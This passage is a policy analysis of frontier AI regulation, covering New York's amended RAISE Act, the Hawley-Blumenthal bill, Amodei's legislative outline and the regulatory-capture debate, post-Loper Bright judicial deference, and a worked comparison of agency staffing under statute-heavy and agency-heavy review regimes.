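New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so someone would have had to judge that risk for each model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under amendments she signed in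 March 2026, the Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended Act still gives New York's regulators more discretion than California's have. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says it may do so "as needed" to implement the Act. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office can also accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, and that the attorney general shares enforcement.

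The office probably couldn't create an approval stage by rule, because the Act contains no approval requirement for a rule to implement. It might be able to require more detail in a risk assessment. The department supervises banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on them since 2017, so it has experience enforcing written procedures but not testing frontier models.

The choice of agency affects staffing as much as the choice of powers does. In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. A law that spreads model reviews across many agencies needs many teams of specialists, who are scarce.

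The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gives the job of evaluating models to the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and is used to classified work. Developers would have to take part in its programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Nobody could release a model above the threshold without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer could release a model the day after receiving a report that it helps amateurs build weapons.

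The bill also doesn't define "participate". If the department decides that participating means waiting until the tests are finished, the bill becomes a licensing system with no time limit. If sending the files is enough, the model can be on sale before anyone has tested it. Leaving the word undefined would therefore leave the most important decision in the bill to the agency or a court. A broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a title with the same section headings, so the scheme may outlast the original bill.

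### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. As Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) describes the plan, developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. Capability thresholds would hold back models whose safety hadn't kept up. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts that wait at 60 to 90 days.

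The decisions in the outline differ in how much staff and judgement they require. The statute would set the length of a waiting period, so officials would mainly have to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last. (Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait, but of only 14 days.) Embedded evaluators take far more people. Apollo Research put six into OpenAI for its pilot, and six at each of five leading developers would make 30, three-quarters of the worked example's staff. Deciding when to block a training run takes the most judgement.

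David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan won't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on compliance, and a startup with $50 million spends 10 per cent.

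Sacks had made a related complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually catch startups far from the frontier. He has a point there, because a training run of any fixed size keeps getting cheaper.

Drafting can address much of this objection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would cover a model above 10^25 FLOP only if its developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A $50 million startup would be exempt whatever it trained. The November outline also covers only companies at or near the frontier. A law can set a separate threshold for businesses that customise someone else's model. California's vetoed SB 1047,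 for example, treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against a bare compute threshold than against these versions.

According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. That is true, but it doesn't help Amodei much, because it is an argument for covering the small developers his outline exempts, and a law that covered them would impose the costs Sacks describes.

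Carpenter and Moss's test for capture would require Sacks to show that the rules serve the public worse than the alternative and that the companies intended this. Anthropic would be giving a government the power to stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd thing to lobby for if it only wanted to burden rivals. But its competitors would face the same power, and Anthropic might expect to satisfy the testers more easily.

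Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized Amodei's September essay from the opposite side. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The November outline addresses his objection better than Sacks's because it calls for a law. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

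Anthropic's June framework also proposes safeguards against misuse of the power to block models, and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and extend it as evaluators improve. A gradual start makes sense while the agency is still hiring. The statute could let it demand information immediately, but block releases only once it has enough staff to use that power well.

### What American courts now let an agency decide

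In the United States, vague statutory wording is riskier for an agency than it was before *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal fisheries agency wanted more observers on herring boats than its budget would cover, so it required boat owners to hire certified private ones, at up to $710 a day by its own estimate. The statute allowed the agency to require observers but had no plain wording that made these owners pay for them.

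Lower courts upheld the rule under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

Judicial deference may make a large difference to whether an agency wins in court. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) covers appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won about 77 per cent of the time when judges applied *Chevron* and about 39 per cent when judges gave the agency's reading of the statute no deference. The gap may overstate the effect of deference, because judges may have declined to defer mostly when the agency's case was already weak.

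The Court has said that Congress can still give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term, or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and explained its decision properly. Courts also still respect agencies' technical findings. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' fact-heavy choices.

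The Department of Energy would lose in court if it applied the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's deployment ban to a model that a developer only uses internally, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody. The department could still require the developer to participate in the programme, since that duty covers anyone who takes steps to start a training run above the threshold. If the department said that participating means waiting for test results, a judge would decide whether that is the best reading of the bill and would give little weight to the department's expertise in AI. The department would have a much better chance if Congress had written "participate, in the manner the Secretary considers appropriate". If a statute let the Secretary block models that pose an unreasonable risk, it would be largely up to the Secretary to decide, and justify, whether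 guiding amateurs through 6 of 20 dangerous steps is unreasonable.

Some other rulings point the same way:

- *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. A power to halt the training of leading AI models would almost certainly qualify.
- *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) entitles people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud to a jury when it seeks civil penalties. An AI agency that wanted to impose large fines through its own judges would face the same challenge.
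- *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) starts the six-year limit for challenging a rule when the rule first injures the company. A startup founded in 2034 could therefore attack a rule from 2028.

An agency with vague powers therefore needs more litigators, and it pays them from the same budget as its testers. *Loper Bright* interprets a federal law, so it doesn't govern how New York's courts treat rules from the state's new office. EU judges also decide for themselves what the law means, but they usually defer to the Commission's complex technical assessments unless it has made a manifest error.

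### One borderline model under two regimes

Two imaginary regimes each have the worked example's 40 technical staff, 60 flagged models a year and threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The statute-heavy law names a hacking test, allows the model 50 million tokens per attempt, and bars release of any model that succeeds in more than 50 per cent of attempts. The agency-heavy law lets officials choose the tests and block any model that poses an unreasonable risk.

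A developer trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and it succeeds in 48 per cent of attempts at the listed token budget. If each doubling of the budget adds five percentage points, the success rate would be about 65 per cent with ten times as many tokens, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford.

Under the statute-heavy law, reviewers check the compute estimate, confirm that the developer ran the test properly, and rerun part of it. At six person-weeks a model, all 60 models take 360 of the agency's 1,056 person-weeks. The borderline model passes the test and goes on sale. A reviewer who suspects that it would do far better with more tokens can only write a memo to the legislature, even though the agency has 696 person-weeks that it has no legal way to use. The same law bars a model that scores 52 per cent but has excellent safeguards, because the test measures only capability. If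 the developer had estimated its compute at 9.5 × 10^25, within the 30 per cent error that the European Commission tolerates, the agency would not have reviewed the model.

Under the agency-heavy law, reviewers raise the token budget and find the 65 per cent. They then have to decide whether that is too high, hear the developer's reply and write reasons that a court will accept. The review takes 48 person-weeks instead of the usual 24. The developer points out that a rival's model with 63 per cent has been on sale since spring, after a different team cleared it. The agency must explain the difference or treat both models alike, and a politician may call about the case in the meantime. If 20 of the 60 models are as difficult as this one, the year's reviews take 1,920 person-weeks, nearly twice what the agency has. The agency can judge the borderline model better than the statute would, but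 its decision may come many months late or be rushed to arrive on time.

A mixed law does better with the same staff. Suppose it requires every model to take the listed test and lets officials open a full review of any that comes close to the limit. The routine checks take 360 person-weeks, which leaves enough time for 14 full reviews of 48 person-weeks each. Covering all 20 difficult models would take 10 more reviewers, compared with 33 under the agency-heavy law.

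That saving depends on the listed test picking out the right 20 models. A model with a dangerous ability that the test doesn't measure would score well below the limit and be cleared with the routine ones, unless officials could also open a review for reasons the statute doesn't list.
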